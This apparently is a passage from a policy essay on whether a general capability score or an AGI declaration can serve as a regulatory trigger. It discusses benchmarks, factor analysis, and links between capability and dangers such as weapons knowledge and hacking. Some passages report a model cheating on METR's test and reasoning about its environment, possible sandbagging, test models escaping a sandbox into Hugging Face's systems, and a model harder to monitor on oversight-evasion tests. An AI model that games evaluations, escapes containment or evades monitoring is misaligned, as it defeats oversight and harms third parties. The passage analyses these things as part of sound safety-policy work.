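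A company can also lower its score without meaning to. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers eleven lucrative fields, and Kan, Megalaa and Patel report in *GDPx* (2026) that the best model scored 12 per cent. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) identifies that model as Claude Opus 5.5 and puts GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6 per cent. SemiAnalysis believes that both scored lower because safety filters made them refuse some tasks. If it leaves out cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, where the filters were active, Astra comes first. The filters make the models less useful to criminals, but they also make them look less capable, and a thief who stole the weights could run the models without them.

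The model may distort the result too. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is a small-scale example of Goodhart's law, since it pursued the score instead of doing the work. METR also saw it reasoning about its test environment. A model that can recognise a test could in principle underperform on purpose, though METR did not report that GPT-5.6 Sol had done so.

A score is somewhat harder to manipulate when it is part of a contract between parties with opposing interests. If Microsoft and OpenAI had tied their deal to a score, OpenAI would have wanted a high one and Microsoft a low one, and each would have scrutinised the other's methods. A company that sets a safety threshold for itself has no counterparty to scrutinise its methods.

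### What would make a score usable

The rule should name a frozen version of the test, with a dated list of tasks, a formula for combining them, the harness, the effort setting, the budget and the treatment of cheating. It should also say how to handle missing results. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a comparison on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, in which GPT-6.2 Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Claude Fable 5.2's covered only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. If Fable had averaged 50 on its 113 tasks, counting the other nine as zeros would have cut its score to about 46, a large change compared with Astra's reported lead of 5.5 points.

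Models will eventually score near the maximum on a frozen test, so the rule also needs an expiry date and a method for replacing the test. The drafters could require testers to run the same group of models on the old and new versions, then set the new threshold so that the same models fall above and below it. Epoch uses overlapping results for a similar purpose. The parties would agree to the method in advance, and neither could use a new version to renegotiate the deal.

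The questions should be held out, meaning that developers never see them before the test. ARC Prize reports its headline scores on games it does not publish in full. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording familiar questions or substituting similar ones. A sharp drop in the score would suggest that the model had memorised the originals.

Every score needs a margin of error, and the rule has to specify how to use it. Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them, gives a margin for each model's score. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's rankings, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 plus or minus 10 and Gemini 4 Argon at 1,520 plus or minus 5, and treats gaps within the margin as ties. A trigger has to be either met or not met, so its rule can't leave such cases undecided. METR's usual method would put GPT-5.6 Sol at 5, 11.3 or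 40 hours, depending on whether the rule used the bottom of the interval, the best estimate or the top.

For safeguards, the top of the range is the better choice, partly because uncertainty would then count against the developer, who would have good reason to give testers more time and access. If the rule used the bottom, vague results would help the developer. Drafters could also add a buffer, as Karnofsky suggests. The best estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would have met a ten-hour trigger under all three ways of counting.

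The tester should be independent, and current arrangements fall short of that. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust oversight. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and five tasks, and Anthropic could review and edit the text. METR said it was not trying to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. A tester whose result had legal force would need the right to publish it without permission. It would also have to test the model with its safety filters off, and METR did receive a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them.

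Even a careful score needs evidence that it measures what it is supposed to. Stanford's AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that developers often build AI benchmarks with no formal concept of validity, reliability or calibration. Aviation offers a more mature example. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, runs an English test for aviation staff and publishes statistics on its reliability and limits. It states that this documentation is not in itself a regulatory decision. National aviation authorities remain responsible for licensing and decide whether a test result meets the international standard.

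An AI regulator could work in the same way without making the trigger ineffective. If a system scored above the threshold, the regulator would have to decide within, say, 30 days whether the milestone had been reached. The safeguards would apply in the meantime, and the regulator would have to publish its reasons if it decided that the milestone had not been reached.

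## Whether one score tracks the separate dangers

Even a carefully measured general-ability score can replace separate thresholds only if the dangers rise with it. A regulator who tests general ability and skips the tests on weapons, hacking and loss of control is assuming that the highest-scoring models are also the most dangerous. Researchers have checked parts of this assumption with a method psychologists developed to study human intelligence.

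### How researchers look for a common factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explained this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats AI models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. The researcher rescales each benchmark's scores to the same average and spread, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores vary more. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. If all the weights are positive, a model with a high sum does well on most of the benchmarks, and researchers call the sum a general factor.

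The "share of variance" is the proportion of all the differences in the table that this one sum reproduces. It depends on the correlations between benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks move in step and 0 means that they are unrelated. If every pair of *K* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*:

share = (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

Five uncorrelated benchmarks would give 20 per cent, and five perfectly correlated ones would give 100. In one of Krakauer's analyses, the average correlation among five benchmarks was 0.71, for which the formula gives 77 per cent, the share he reports.

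Most studies find a strong general factor. Besides Krakauer's, they include Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and Ren, Basart and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024), which also compares general ability with results on safety tests.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the main factor |
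|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | 12 | 71% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Krakauer puts the usual figure for human test batteries at 40 to 60 per cent, so AI models look more one-dimensional than people do. But *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors among 29 models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors were related, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to the choice of tests. Factor analysis assumes that the tests cover most of the relevant abilities, and psychologists took decades to develop such tests for people.

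### Why the factor can look stronger than it is

AI models are not a random sample of a population. Later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything, so a table that mixes models from 2023 and 2025 will show high correlations even between largely unrelated abilities. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the main factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. He also points out that models learn from overlapping internet text and that developers work to improve scores on known benchmarks, neither of which has a close parallel in human testing.

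Epoch AI, which found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, gives a similar warning. Models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A regulator mostly has to compare models from the same few months, and there the correlation should be weaker. If a general score and a dangerous ability have a correlation of *r* across all models, and the general scores of the leading models are only *u* times as spread out, the correlation among the leading models is

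*r*′ = *ru* / √(*r*²*u*² + 1 − *r*²)

provided the dangerous ability scatters around the general score as much as before. With *r* at 0.85 and *u* at one third, *r*′ is 0.47. A score that predicts a danger very well over five years of models may therefore say little about which of this season's models is the worrying one.

The factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. The later group has only four models, so this is weak evidence at best.

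In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component, general capability, captures about half of the variance in Epoch's benchmark data. A second component, only borderline significant, favours models that are good at acting on a computer and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

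The same post gives two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance everywhere, so raising it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores look nearly the same in both. Epoch AI takes the Claude dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, and thinks the heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

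Rule-makers need to know why general scores and dangerous abilities such as hacking rise together. If a model can't become much better at hacking without a higher general score, they can use the general score as a warning. If the two rise together only because developers are investing in a particular mix of abilities, the score is a reliable warning only while that mix stays the same.

### Dangerous knowledge and dangerous behaviour

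Ren and colleagues directly tested whether danger grows with general capability. They gave each model a capability score, taken from the first component of 12 ordinary benchmarks, and measured how closely the models' safety test results followed that score. They scored the safety tests so that higher meant safer. The table reverses the signs, so a positive number means that danger grows with general capability.

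| Danger | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge relevant to biological weapons | 0.88 |
| Knowledge relevant to cyberattacks | 0.86 |
| Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | 0.81 |
| Sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | 0.67 |
| Seeking power in text adventure games | 0.46 |
| Giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals) | 0.28 to 0.43 |

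For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams that test much the same thing. A general score predicted a model's knowledge of pathogens at least as well as one of those exams predicts the other. This is the best evidence for a single milestone, but it is limited because the knowledge tests were multiple-choice and the models ranged from tiny ones to the largest open models of early 2024, which is a wide enough range to raise any correlation.

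Knowledge is also only part of the danger. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that leading models have far surpassed experts with doctorates on its biology questions, on which the experts scored 38 per cent. But it says knowledge alone falls far short of the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give, so it also tests whether models can write protocols and fix failed experiments.

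*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the route from a chatbot to a chemical or biological weapon into stages. It measures 12 commercial models' knowledge, their resistance to persistent attempts to extract it, and the usability of their answers once they comply. Correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every family of models, but resistance improved only in some. Models that refused more often didn't give less usable answers when they complied. The AI judge used for these results gave scores about 20 points higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale, but it put the models in roughly the same order, so Jin and colleagues use its scores only to rank them.

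Studies of what models choose to do find an even weaker link. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models would use dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry, hacking and self-copying. The correlation between a model's safety on this test and its standing on a popular chatbot leaderboard was about 0.10. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examined eight AI agents that operate a phone. General skill correlated at 0.91 with whether an agent did anything relevant at a risky moment, but at only 0.24 with whether it then chose the safe action. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 performed almost equally on ordinary tasks (53.0 and 52.8 per cent), but chose safely 88 and 31 per cent of the time, respectively.

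Small samples can make links between capability and specific dangers look stronger than they are. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that a correlation between capability and misalignment shrank in size from 0.45 to 0.16 when the sample grew from 21 models to 40. After the paper adjusted for capability, the company that built a model accounted for about a third of the remaining variation on one safety measure and more than half on another. Equally capable models from different companies can therefore differ greatly in safety.

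This suggests that a general score is a better trigger for some rules than for others. If a thief runs stolen weights without the safeguards, the danger depends on what the model knows and can do, which does rise with the score. A rule on securing weights could therefore reasonably use one. A rule on public release can't, because the public uses the model with its safeguards on, and their quality depends on the developer.

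Autonomy is closer to knowledge in this respect. Epoch AI noted that when it launched its capabilities index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. It also reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Together, these figures imply a doubling about every 4.3 months, close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's data. In chrisg777's notes, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a typical single benchmark predicts the time horizon less well than the combined score does. But METR's tasks resemble many of the index's benchmarks, so the close match shows little about whether a model would evade human control.

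### Jaggedness, from consultants to cyberattacks

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment on office work. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group who had access to GPT-4. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* circulated for several years before *Organization Science* published it. One task was within the model's abilities. According to MIT Sloan, the other was just outside the model's abilities because the researchers designed it so that GPT-4 would make an error.

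Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) gives the results for the 758 consultants on two tasks. The first was to invent and market a product, and consultants with AI finished 12 per cent more of the work, 25 per cent faster and at 40 per cent higher quality. The second was a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of the consultants got it right, compared with 60 and 71 per cent in the two groups with AI.

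AI models have improved, but their abilities remain uneven. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test built on a complex board game, and the first results suggest that AI still struggles to learn from experience. The worrying case for governance is the opposite one, in which a dangerous ability is far ahead of the average.

Hacking is the clearest case. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculates a time horizon for hacking tasks at an 80 per cent success level, much as METR does for software. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

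AISI cautions that its test can no longer measure how far ahead Mythos Preview is, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the model completed all six every time. AISI also doesn't know whether the two models represent a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different method. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Mythos Preview's lead was in exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI is less sure that it was much better at finding flaws, because companies were also spending far more on the search. The maintainer of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, reported that the model found one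 minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

The general index showed no jump of this size. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* describes an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who found that Mythos broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not the trend across all companies. In his view, Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes that the analysis is meaningful. If Naam is right, a regulator who watched only the general index would have seen nothing unusual that spring.

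### What a gap costs in lead time

Epoch AI puts its separate indexes for mathematics, software and hacking on the same scale as its general one. A model that scores 155 overall and 160 in mathematics is as good at mathematics as a typical model that scores 160 overall. Readers can therefore convert the gap between two scores into time.

Suppose the general index rises 15 points a year, slightly faster than Epoch AI's figure. A regulator wants 26 weeks' warning before models reach a dangerous level of hacking ability, which normally comes with a general score of 170, so it sets the trigger at 162.5. If a model's cyber ability runs 3 points ahead of its general score, the model reaches the dangerous level at a general score of 167, about ten weeks early, and the regulator gets only 16 weeks' warning. With a lead of 7.5 points, it would get none.

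| Cyber ability ahead of general score by | Danger arrives early by | Lead time left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 3 points | 10 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 6 points | 21 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 9 points | 31 weeks | −5 weeks |
| 12 points | 42 weeks | −16 weeks |

At this pace, the general score rises almost 9 points in seven months. If Mythos Preview's cyber ability was the full seven months ahead of its general score, the trigger would have come about a month after the danger. This comparison is rough because the model may also have been somewhat ahead in general ability. The size of the lead is also very uncertain. A 3-month lead would have left half the warning, while a 13-month lead would have made the trigger about seven months late.

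Faster progress shortens the warning even without a gap. If the index rose 30 points a year, the same 7.5-point margin would last 13 weeks. A regulator could set the trigger lower, but at 15 points a year it would need a trigger of 153.5 to keep 26 weeks' warning against a 9-point gap. A model with no gap would then carry the safeguards for about 13 months before it became dangerous, and companies would complain, with some reason, that the rule was mostly catching harmless models.

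### Why the link breaks

A company that trained its model heavily on hacking would raise its cyber score quickly but its general score only slightly. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its field. Capabilities can also change between versions of the same model. A later snapshot of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, one of which no model had completed before. A rule that required only one test per model would have relied on the earlier, weaker version.

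What a model can do also depends on its tools and the money spent running it. To compare models over time, AISI limits each attempt at a task to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, but it says this understates what the models can do. Its network simulations allow up to 100 million tokens, and it finds that performance would probably keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models. Two models with the same general score may therefore differ greatly in what a well-funded attacker could get out of them.

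The danger also depends on safeguards, which are partly outside the model. Jin and colleagues found that filters on the company's servers silently dropped up to 78.6 per cent of requests to some models before any visible refusal. Separating these dropped requests from the models' own refusals changed the models' ranking by expected harm. A company could switch off such a filter, or forget to apply it to a new product, without changing the model or its score.

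### Ability spread over many systems

These comparisons assume that there is one model to test. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a group of AI agents that each fall short of general intelligence but have complementary skills. Companies can already do what no single employee can. Agents might do the same inside a fully automated firm, or they might trade with one another in a market where prices determine what each works on. The paper adds that narrow specialists may be cheaper than one system that does everything, which would give businesses a reason to build the patchwork.

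A rule might require a score of at least 50 in each of ten abilities. If one model passes on coding and mathematics, a second on planning and memory, and a third on dealing with people, but each falls short on other abilities, none of them meets the trigger. Software that sends each part of a job to the right model might pass on all ten, and no developer would have tested that combination before release.

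*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) identifies the same gap between checking each agent and checking the whole system. Testing complete systems, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, helps if one company sells the whole system, but not if a customer assembles it from three companies' models.

The patchwork is still a hypothesis, and its obvious weakness is that every hand-off between agents can introduce a mistake, so reliability falls as it does in a job made up of many tasks. A single strong model may be simpler and more reliable. But if a trigger applied only to single models, whether it covered general capability would depend on which approach the market favored.

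### A cheap first screen

A general score could be used to select models for labor-intensive tests, even if it can't settle which models are dangerous. METR's template uses its general threshold this way. Calculating a general score takes little extra work because developers already publish many of the necessary results, while a laboratory trial or a simulated network attack takes specialists weeks.

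How well this works depends on the correlation between general scores and danger. Suppose a regulator wants to catch the most dangerous tenth of models but runs the full tests only on the 30 per cent with the highest general scores. If both general scores and danger follow a bell curve, the regulator catches the following share.

| Correlation | Roughly corresponds to | Share of the most dangerous tenth caught |
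|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Weapons knowledge, all models | 94% |
| 0.47 | The same, leading models only | 63% |
| 0.10 | Willingness to use dangerous abilities | 36% |
| 0 | Choosing models at random | 30% |

For knowledge across all models, the screen offers a good trade-off. The regulator does less than a third of the work and misses about one dangerous model in seventeen. Among the leading models alone, it would miss more than a third of the dangerous ones, so it should test every leading model, which is feasible because there are few of them. For behaviour, the screen is barely better than choosing models at random.

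Training compute is another easy way to screen models. Among models whose training compute Ren and colleagues knew or could estimate, compute correlated at 0.83 to 0.91 with the three kinds of weapons knowledge, about as strongly as the capability score did. A developer also knows its compute budget before training starts. The study's data predate models that gain much of their ability from reasoning at length, so compute may track weapons knowledge less closely now.

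Either screen would miss a small model trained mainly on virus genomes or on stolen software exploits. The rule would also need to send any model that a developer trains specifically on hazardous material straight to the full tests, whatever its general score.

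## Whether reaching AGI changes anything

Definitions and scores for AGI are useful only if something important happens around the point they mark. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI would not bring a sudden change in AI systems or in their effects on the world. They conclude that businesses, governments and safety researchers have no reason to act when a company declares it has built AGI.

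### The argument, premise by premise

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI differs in two ways from the atomic bomb, to which many people liken it. First, anyone could see that the Manhattan Project had succeeded in building a bomb, because a bomb either explodes or doesn't, but they argue that no level of AI ability is distinct enough for people to notice when AI passes it. Second, the first atomic bombs had an immediate effect, since they helped to end the Second World War, whereas they argue that an AI ability changes nothing until people put it to use.

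They expect that to take decades, and they apply the same reasoning to rivalry between countries. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. They thought neither country could keep its methods secret for long, because hundreds of thousands of people understand the technology. A lead of a few months would therefore matter little, and the advantage would go to the country whose firms made the best use of AI. They also doubt that AGI would guarantee faster long-run growth, because the slowest sectors hold back the rest, and they point out that steam power alone would not have given the Roman Empire an industrial revolution.

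Their next premise is that there is no level of ability at which people automatically lose control of AI. They distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks people give it, from power, which is how much it can change the world. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines "powerful AI" partly by abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, and partly by freedoms, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. People decide whether to grant those freedoms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to be wary of deploying AI without oversight, and they want regulation to reinforce that caution where necessary.

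Their last premise is that every type of AGI definition has a serious flaw.

| What the definition uses | Example | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on the world | AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Too strict: people can confirm it only after AI has spread through the economy |
| Inner workings | AI understands and reasons as people do | Too strict: nobody can observe it, and AI could transform the economy without it |
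| Test results | AI matches people on science and mathematics exams | Too weak: developers can train for the tests without making AI useful |

They illustrate the last flaw by imagining an improved version of o3, a model OpenAI had just released. This version could always find the right web page and run any code it needed, so if asked to play chess, it would download a chess program and beat any person. It would plausibly meet some definitions of AGI, but it could not learn from experience without retraining, and they expect it would fail badly at many real-world tasks.

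The conclusion that declaring AGI has no implications for businesses was too sweeping even when it was published, because a declaration would have mattered a great deal to Microsoft and OpenAI, whose contract still contained an AGI clause.

### People who say AGI has arrived

Events since then have mostly supported the premise that AGI is hard to observe. Toner, who compares AGI to a "fuzzy cloud", counted serious claims of its arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026. She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general but not at human level in most ways.

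Narayanan and Kapoor describe two reactions to o3. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra disputes a claim about Claude Opus 4.5. The novelist Robin Sloan thinks AGI is here but says "when exactly it arrived, we'll never know" (quoted in Willison 2026).

| Date | Who made the claim | System | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Tyler Cowen, economist | o3 | He knows AGI when he sees it |
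| April 2025 | Ethan Mollick, management professor | o3 | It is a "jagged AGI" |
| Around the end of 2025 | Dean Ball, policy writer | Claude Opus 4.5 | It meets the definition in OpenAI's Charter |
| January 2026 | Robin Sloan | Language models in general | They are not limited to one purpose |
| September 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | GPT-6 Astra, perhaps | His personal judgement |
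| September 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive | GPT-6 Astra | None given |

Brockman made the most prominent claim, telling journalists on 3 September that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and leaving users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that when he later reposted Huang's statement, he said the new era had begun "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

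AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The AI researcher Gary Marcus made the same complaint and applied a test he had earlier proposed with Miles Brundage, which treats success on eight of ten varied tasks as strong evidence of AGI. Marcus said Astra managed one or two. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, still put AGI in the future after Astra's release. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he now expects it in 2028 or 2029, whereas in December 2025 he said it might be five to ten years away.

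If a contract said only "when AGI arrives", its parties could therefore cite credible people for any date from April 2025 to 2029. Toner suggested using "superintelligence" instead for some purposes, because AI that far exceeds people still seemed distant enough for the word to indicate a clear direction. That may not last, since Elon Musk declared on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, without naming a model. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

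Brockman's statement did not oblige OpenAI to do anything, because the AGI clause was gone by then. But OpenAI did act on a narrower finding about the same model. After judging that Astra had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety policy, OpenAI delayed the release for more testing and limited the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. This contrast is the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion, but it is weaker than it looks because OpenAI had written consequences into its cybersecurity threshold and none into AGI.

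### Points that might bring a real break

Even if AGI is too vague to mark a sudden change, a more specific development might, and Toner suggests four. Fully automated AI research could lead to an explosion in AI's abilities. AI as adaptable as people could cause huge and permanent job losses. Self-sufficient AI would no longer need people and could dispense with them. If AI became conscious or otherwise deserved moral consideration, people should radically change how they treat it.

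Automated AI research has the most support as a milestone that would change something. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 458* that a system able to develop its own successor could set off repeated self-improvement and transform the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, because AI research also depends on computing power, real-world data and researchers' willingness to pursue unpopular ideas. But they concede that they could be wrong and that unlimited acceleration might produce some sudden effects. They therefore want early warning systems for self-improvement. They say definitions of AGI don't capture it, since AI could meet a definition while far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting the definition.

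The speedup METR found at Anthropic, roughly a doubling, shows what such a warning might look like. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and rarely worked alone. In informal polls, they guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because faster individual work does not mean the company speeds up equally.

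METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the evidence could show other developers how to go faster.

The self-sufficient AI population is a very different milestone. Cotra defines it as a set of AI systems, with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AI systems would first have to maintain their power supply and the buildings that house their chips. They could then fit more copies on the same hardware by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, make silicon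 wafers, etch chips and build new data centres. Over longer periods they would need to replace scarce materials and survive threats such as geomagnetic storms.

Cotra chose this milestone because an AI that killed everyone before it could look after itself would also destroy itself. The milestone is also much more vivid than "most cognitive tasks", and nobody can claim that a chatbot has already met it. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

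Self-sufficiency would come far too late to serve as a trigger. Cotra accepts that AI might take over the world while still relying on people for some physical work, and she says developers should not wait for self-sufficiency before adding safeguards. She also expects a period in which robots and AI do most of the work and nobody knows whether the few remaining people are essential. The milestone is more useful for working out earlier warning signs. A regulator could, for example, track how long a chip factory or power station could run without human staff, and require safeguards well before it could do so indefinitely.

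Some of the danger from loss of control may not depend on reaching a milestone. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had granted them that access, which is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that people decide how much power AI has. They could reply that OpenAI built a poor sandbox and can build a better one. But their premise requires people to keep containing models as the models get better at finding weaknesses, and OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. The incident fits better with their claim that there is no tipping point, since it happened before Brockman announced the AGI era.

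### How the claim of slow diffusion has fared

Eighteen months is too short to confirm a prediction about decades, though it could have been long enough to start undermining one. Derek Thompson quotes Chollet as saying that AI still can't do any job from 2022 end to end, including translation and customer support. Employment and pay for radiologists, whose work once looked easy to automate, are still rising. People can also be slow to use the AI tools they already have. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan cited Altman's admission that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 per cent of its paying users had been using its newer models on a given day.

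Other evidence fits his view less well. Anthropic's revenue growth suggests that adoption, at least, need not take decades. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor used the lack of a useful travel-booking agent as an example of the gap between what AI can do and the products available. In OpenAI's launch video, Astra booked a tennis court and searched for food while it did other work. A company's own video is weak evidence of reliability, and booking a tennis court is easier than booking a holiday, but the gap has clearly narrowed.

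Narayanan also said in an interview that he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI has since launched Dots, an always-on agent based on Astra. When Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *AI #188*, he was only starting to try it and had not decided whether it was useful. Customers' experience with such agents over the next year will test the diffusion claim better than another benchmark.

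AI companies are the clearest exception so far. Cotra expected them to adopt AI quickly, since they face little regulation and already automate as much of their own research as they can. Anthropic's pace doubled within about a year, which fits her expectation and surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. The doubling also weakens the premise that a few months' lead is unimportant, at least between laboratories, because at twice the old pace a six-month lead contains as much progress as a year's lead used to.

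Narayanan and Kapoor have updated their position but still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of social transformation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they are setting up a research organisation that will, among other things, look for early signs of self-improvement. They also argue that most tests of self-improvement use tasks with easily checked results, and that AI does much worse on open-ended work. In their own trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. METR similarly warns that its estimate may exaggerate the real improvement because it relies on easily checked tasks.

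The decades-long estimate probably fits some risks better than others. Mass replacement of workers requires thousands of firms to change how they operate, so a government should have time to notice. A cyberattack needs only one capable attacker and doesn't require the victim to reorganise. Slow adoption by insurers and hospitals would also do little to delay an acceleration inside a laboratory. The essay's case against treating AGI as an economic milestone is therefore stronger than its case against urgent safeguards.

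### A line that marks no break

A supporter of an AGI trigger could accept that nothing sudden happens at AGI and still want a fixed threshold. Most countries treat people as adults from their eighteenth birthday, even though nobody matures overnight. The rule works because maturity rises with age on average, a birth certificate shows whether someone has reached the threshold, and people can't change when they were born. Testing every teenager's maturity would cost far more and give officials room for favouritism.

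Narayanan and Kapoor's point about gradual change doesn't defeat this reply, since ageing is gradual too. Their point about definitions is a stronger objection, because nothing establishes that a system is AGI the way a birth certificate establishes a person's age. A company can also influence when it appears to reach AGI, by choosing the test or by declaring early when it wants publicity. And an error about one AI model could affect millions of people, far more than an error about one 18-year-old.

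A vague term can still serve as a legal standard. Toner notes that justice and freedom are fuzzy ideas and still useful, and courts have long applied terms such as "reasonable care". But courts usually apply such terms after someone has suffered harm, and they have years of earlier cases to guide them. An AGI trigger has to work before the harm occurs, and it has to work the first time anyone uses it.

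Lawmakers also set different minimum ages for activities they thought called for different degrees of maturity. In most of the United States, people can drive at about 16, vote at 18 and buy alcohol at 21. By the same reasoning, a regulator might set separate capability thresholds for hacking, biological weapons and automated research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for "dramatic acceleration". Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. The threshold is conventional, since nothing special happens at exactly twice the old speed, but a round number gives people something to check.

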